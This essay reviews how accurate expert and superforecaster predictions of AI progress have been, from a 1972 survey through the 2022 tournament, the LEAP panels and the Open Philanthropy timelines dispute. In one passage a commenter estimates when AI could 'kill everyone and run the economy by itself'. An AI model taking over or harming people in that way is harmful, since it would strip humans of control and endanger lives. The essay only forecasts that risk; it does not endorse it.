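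The oldest known survey of AI timelines dates from 1972. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent of its 67 British and American computer scientists expected intelligence "at adult human level" within 20 years, 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent expected it to take more than 50 years. The first group was wrong. The second had until 2022, and few people would say that AI had reached adult human level by then. The group that expected the longest wait has therefore been the most accurate so far. It was also the largest, which doesn't fit the usual story that early AI researchers were all too optimistic.

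That story depends partly on unreliable quotations. A 1970 magazine article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained obvious mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A panel's written record is more useful than a collection of such remarks because it includes everyone's answers, not only the memorable ones.

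In the ten years after 2016, adding a few decades to AI experts' forecasts would have made many of those forecasts less accurate, though someone who studied the record in 2016 could reasonably have made that correction.

### How the 2022 tournament turned out

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament finished forecasting in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four AI results and reports the probability each group of participants had given them. Three are scores on the standard tests MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

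| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

It is fairer to say that the forecasters made one large mistake than four separate ones, because rapid progress in language models explains all four results. Someone who had understood that connection might have given the whole set nearly the same chance as Olympiad gold alone, which the experts put at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. If the results had been independent, the experts' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

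The experts were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. This is partly because the experts overestimated progress in climate technology even more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

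This makes the experts' lead on AI harder to interpret. They may have known more about AI than the superforecasters did. Alternatively, specialists may expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, which would make their forecasts more accurate when the field speeds up and less accurate when it stalls. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, so the results can't rule out either explanation.

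Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who does better than five out of six. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

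Many of the questions suited the simple rules, though, because they were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have been useless for AI test scores. The result for trends is more believable as a general lesson because it agrees with older research. In a study of long-term forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Mullins describes earlier analyses for the US defence department in which technology forecasts based on quantitative information were more accurate than other kinds. Forecasts of more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones.

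Panel organisers can't yet use scores like these to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Skill on near-term questions may still be relevant, because with only 38 questions, several of them linked, luck accounts for a good part of anyone's score and would hide a modest relationship. The questions that resolve in 2030 should give a better test.

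### LEAP's forecasts meet events

LEAP started three years later, so its members had already seen forecasters underestimate AI, but several of their own near-term forecasts have still turned out too low.

In late 2025 an expert panel answered a survey about how well AI would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

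The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is based on a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out in a comment that the four best models before it had each solved one, and that between them they had solved three different problems. If the 15 problems were a random sample of hard ones, a score of 5 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent. The resolution rules also push the result up. The set of problems changes over time, and the institute says that a later, lower score won't reduce the outcome, so the best result on any set counts. When many models try many small sets, one of them will eventually score well by chance. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but by less than the headline result suggests.

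LEAP's spring 2026 forecast of how long a software task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year also looks too low. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, but METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' median would be right only if that figure rose by just about 18 minutes over the remaining seven and a half months.

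It doesn't seem to have been. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. That figure can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecast, because it is for 50 percent reliability, which is a lower bar, and METR measured it on new, harder tasks. But the figure for 80 percent reliability would have to be less than an eighth of the 50 percent figure to fall below 3.4 hours. As another rough check, extending the May result to the end of the year gives about 14 hours with a doubling every 3.6 months, and nearly 7 hours even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

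The change of tasks could still make the question hard for LEAP's organisers to score. The same model can do better or worse on a new set of tasks, and an old set stops being informative once models can do nearly everything in it. The official outcome could be 4 hours or 14, depending on which set the resolution criteria require, but either would be above the median forecast.

The most dramatic test so far comes from mathematics. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026 AI produced the decisive work on one of them, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The median forecast was above 50 percent, so on its face it was decent, but it was much worse on timing. A panel member who spread that 60 percent evenly from late 2025 to 2040 would have given about 5 percent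 to the first fourteen months. Most members presumably expected AI to improve over time, so they would have given those months even less.

The resolution criteria matter here too. The institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after a solution is published before considering it, so a question tied to the prize money would stay open until at least 2028. LEAP's question is only whether AI solved a problem or substantially helped, so its organisers can settle it sooner, though "substantially" would be harder to judge in a less clear case.

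Earlier surveys had been less accurate. *Asterisk* magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists dates from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, who expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a famously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2051, and to prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals in 2066. The Riemann hypothesis was solved forty years before the second date. Yet the same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, and no robot could. They were far too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about laundry, so it is hard to correct their forecasts by moving every date in the same direction.

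### The 2016 estimate, ten years on

Karnofsky forecast at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and half that period has now passed. The outcome of any single forecast is weak evidence of its accuracy, and this one is especially hard to refute because "at least 10 percent" also includes 60 percent.

His more specific claims are easier to check. The six researchers thought extensions of deep learning might solve many of AI's core problems, and that these problems might overlap. This has held up well. Programs that converse, write software and prove theorems are all large neural networks, and developers train them in broadly similar ways. The junior group was more accurate on this point than the senior AI100 panel, which wrote, also in 2016, that each application typically needed years of specialised research.

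It is harder to judge Karnofsky's suggestion that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. Someone sympathetic could count three: the transformer network design from 2017, training on huge amounts of text, and later methods for training models to reason step by step. A critic could call all of these refinements of deep learning and count none, or split them into smaller advances and count a dozen. Since AI hasn't yet caused a transition like the industrial revolution, nobody knows how many more are needed.

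Muehlhauser made a bolder prediction in the same year, that high-level machine intelligence wouldn't arrive within ten years. His 70 percent range was 10 to 120 years, or roughly 2026 to 2136. His definition required a machine to match the median worker in 95 percent of occupations, which include plumbing and nursing, and no system could do that by the end of 2026. His prediction was therefore correct, even though AI passed many tests earlier than expected during that decade.

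In a reply under an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Karnofsky says that he now puts the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 percent, and thinks the cumulative chance passes 50 percent by about 2031. A consistent forecaster who gives an event a 10 percent chance should see at most a 20 percent chance of ever raising that forecast to 50 percent. If Karnofsky privately meant 20 percent in 2016, the limit is 40 percent. Either way, his change of mind suggests, though not strongly, that the original figure was too low, because he could be wrong now.

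### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and MIRI had sought money from Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of having bad AI timelines and letting them control its grants. He wrote that as late as 2020 its position centred on Cotra's report, which put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away, and that when its leaders doubted this estimate, they mostly thought AI would take longer. He invited anyone with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

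He didn't accept the 10 percent estimate as a defence, and compared it to a warning given on a sinking ship. While someone is shouting for the passengers to get into the lifeboats, a man in an expensive suit stands up and says that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10 percent chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. This is technically a warning, but its main effect is to make people sit down again.

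Several people replied. One had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and agreed that a median of about thirty years fairly described the organisation's view in 2020. But this person thought it made little difference to grants for technical research, because people who want to reduce a risk tend to plan for the scenarios in which it arrives early, which are easier to influence. Another commenter quoted Karnofsky's 2016 post, in which he said outright that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was important to the priority he gave the subject. This commenter argued that Open Philanthropy would have made very different grants if it had planned only for AI in thirty years or more.

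In his reply, Karnofsky distinguishes good predictions from good decisions. He felt that a 10 to 50 percent chance by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently, and between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what his team should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also knew of very few people who had published comparably specific forecasts that now look better, though he says the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was closer to the truth in one exchange. He thinks following the advice of those with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants, because many of them wanted to put less effort into policy.

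Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He answered that an official who thinks disaster is probably far off, but funds some work just in case, tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good. He also objected to the demand for a better number. When Cotra published her report, he had replied that neither of them knew when transformative AI would arrive, but that if he had to name a direction, her dates were too late.

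One commenter tried to score Cotra and Yudkowsky on when AI will be able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself. He guessed that in 2020 Cotra would have said about 2056. For Yudkowsky, he used a 2017 bet and a 2022 tweet, neither entirely serious, which suggested 2028 to 2030. By his reckoning, Yudkowsky will have been closer if such AI exists before 2037, and Cotra if it comes later. He slightly favored Yudkowsky, giving the earlier outcome a 55 percent chance.

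Yudkowsky has the stronger case so far on the forecasts. Even the former grantee who defended Open Philanthropy thinks Cotra's dates were too late, mainly because her report left out how much AI would speed up its own development. But the organisation's staff were already correcting this. Someone who worked on a later report, which implied shorter timelines, says its basic model existed by December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. The defenders seem to have the stronger case on the grants, because the 2016 post shows that Open Philanthropy was acting on the possibility of early transformative AI when most people thought it remote.

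The ship comparison shows a weakness in how Karnofsky reported the panel's view. He published only a lower bound, "at least 10 percent", because that was all he needed for his decision, but a reader could easily mistake it for a best guess. He could have prevented this by also giving the researchers' median and highest answers.

Another reply describes a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy either treated as senior advisers on AI or worked with closely. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that saying so openly would draw others into building AI without convincing them of the danger. This account is one person's memory of an event he can't describe in detail. If it is accurate, some of the best-placed experts were withholding their shortest timelines, and no published estimate from that period would fully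 reflect them.

### Do errors on tests mean errors on transformative AI?

When an expert misjudges how soon AI will pass a test, how far she should move her date for transformative AI depends on how she thinks the two are related. Suppose that in 2022 she expected Olympiad gold in 2030 and transformative AI in 2050, and the gold came in 2025. If she thinks the two are unrelated, she should keep her date of 2050. If she expects transformative AI a fixed 20 years after Olympiad gold, she should move it to 2045. If she concludes that AI is progressing faster than she thought, she might move it to around 2032, because AI made what she took for eight years of progress in three, and at that rate the remaining 20 years would take seven and a half.

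The history of chess is a reason not to revise forecasts too far when a machine reaches a milestone. According to Muehlhauser, some early AI researchers believed that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion forty years later, and it could do nothing but play chess, so the researchers were wrong about both the date and what the milestone would mean.

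Forecasters have similar doubts about today's tests. In early 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat a score that superforecasters had set on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of those who expected an early win also said it would prove little. The human score dates from 2024 and was set on different questions. Many questions are about weather, sport or share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement, and AI systems get a new attempt every two weeks. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the objections are sound. Whether a forecaster is right or years off about when AI will pass a test, her view of what passing it means may not have changed.

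But this argument gets weaker as the tasks get closer to real work. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and nobody designed it as a test for AI. A task that would take a skilled programmer three days is much more like a job than a multiple-choice exam is. Experts who were wrong about these should be less confident in their longer-range forecasts than experts who misjudged only MMLU.

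The route to transformative AI that the experts had in mind also matters. Faster progress than expected in mathematics and programming is direct evidence about AI that does scientists' work, though transforming the world may also require slow laboratory experiments. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do most paid jobs, because much of that work is physical, and experts have often expected progress on physical tasks too soon, from the household robots of the 1964 panel to the laundry forecast of 2016. An expert surprised by the Riemann proof therefore has good reason to bring forward her date for AI that can replace scientists, but much less reason to change her date for AI that can do most jobs.
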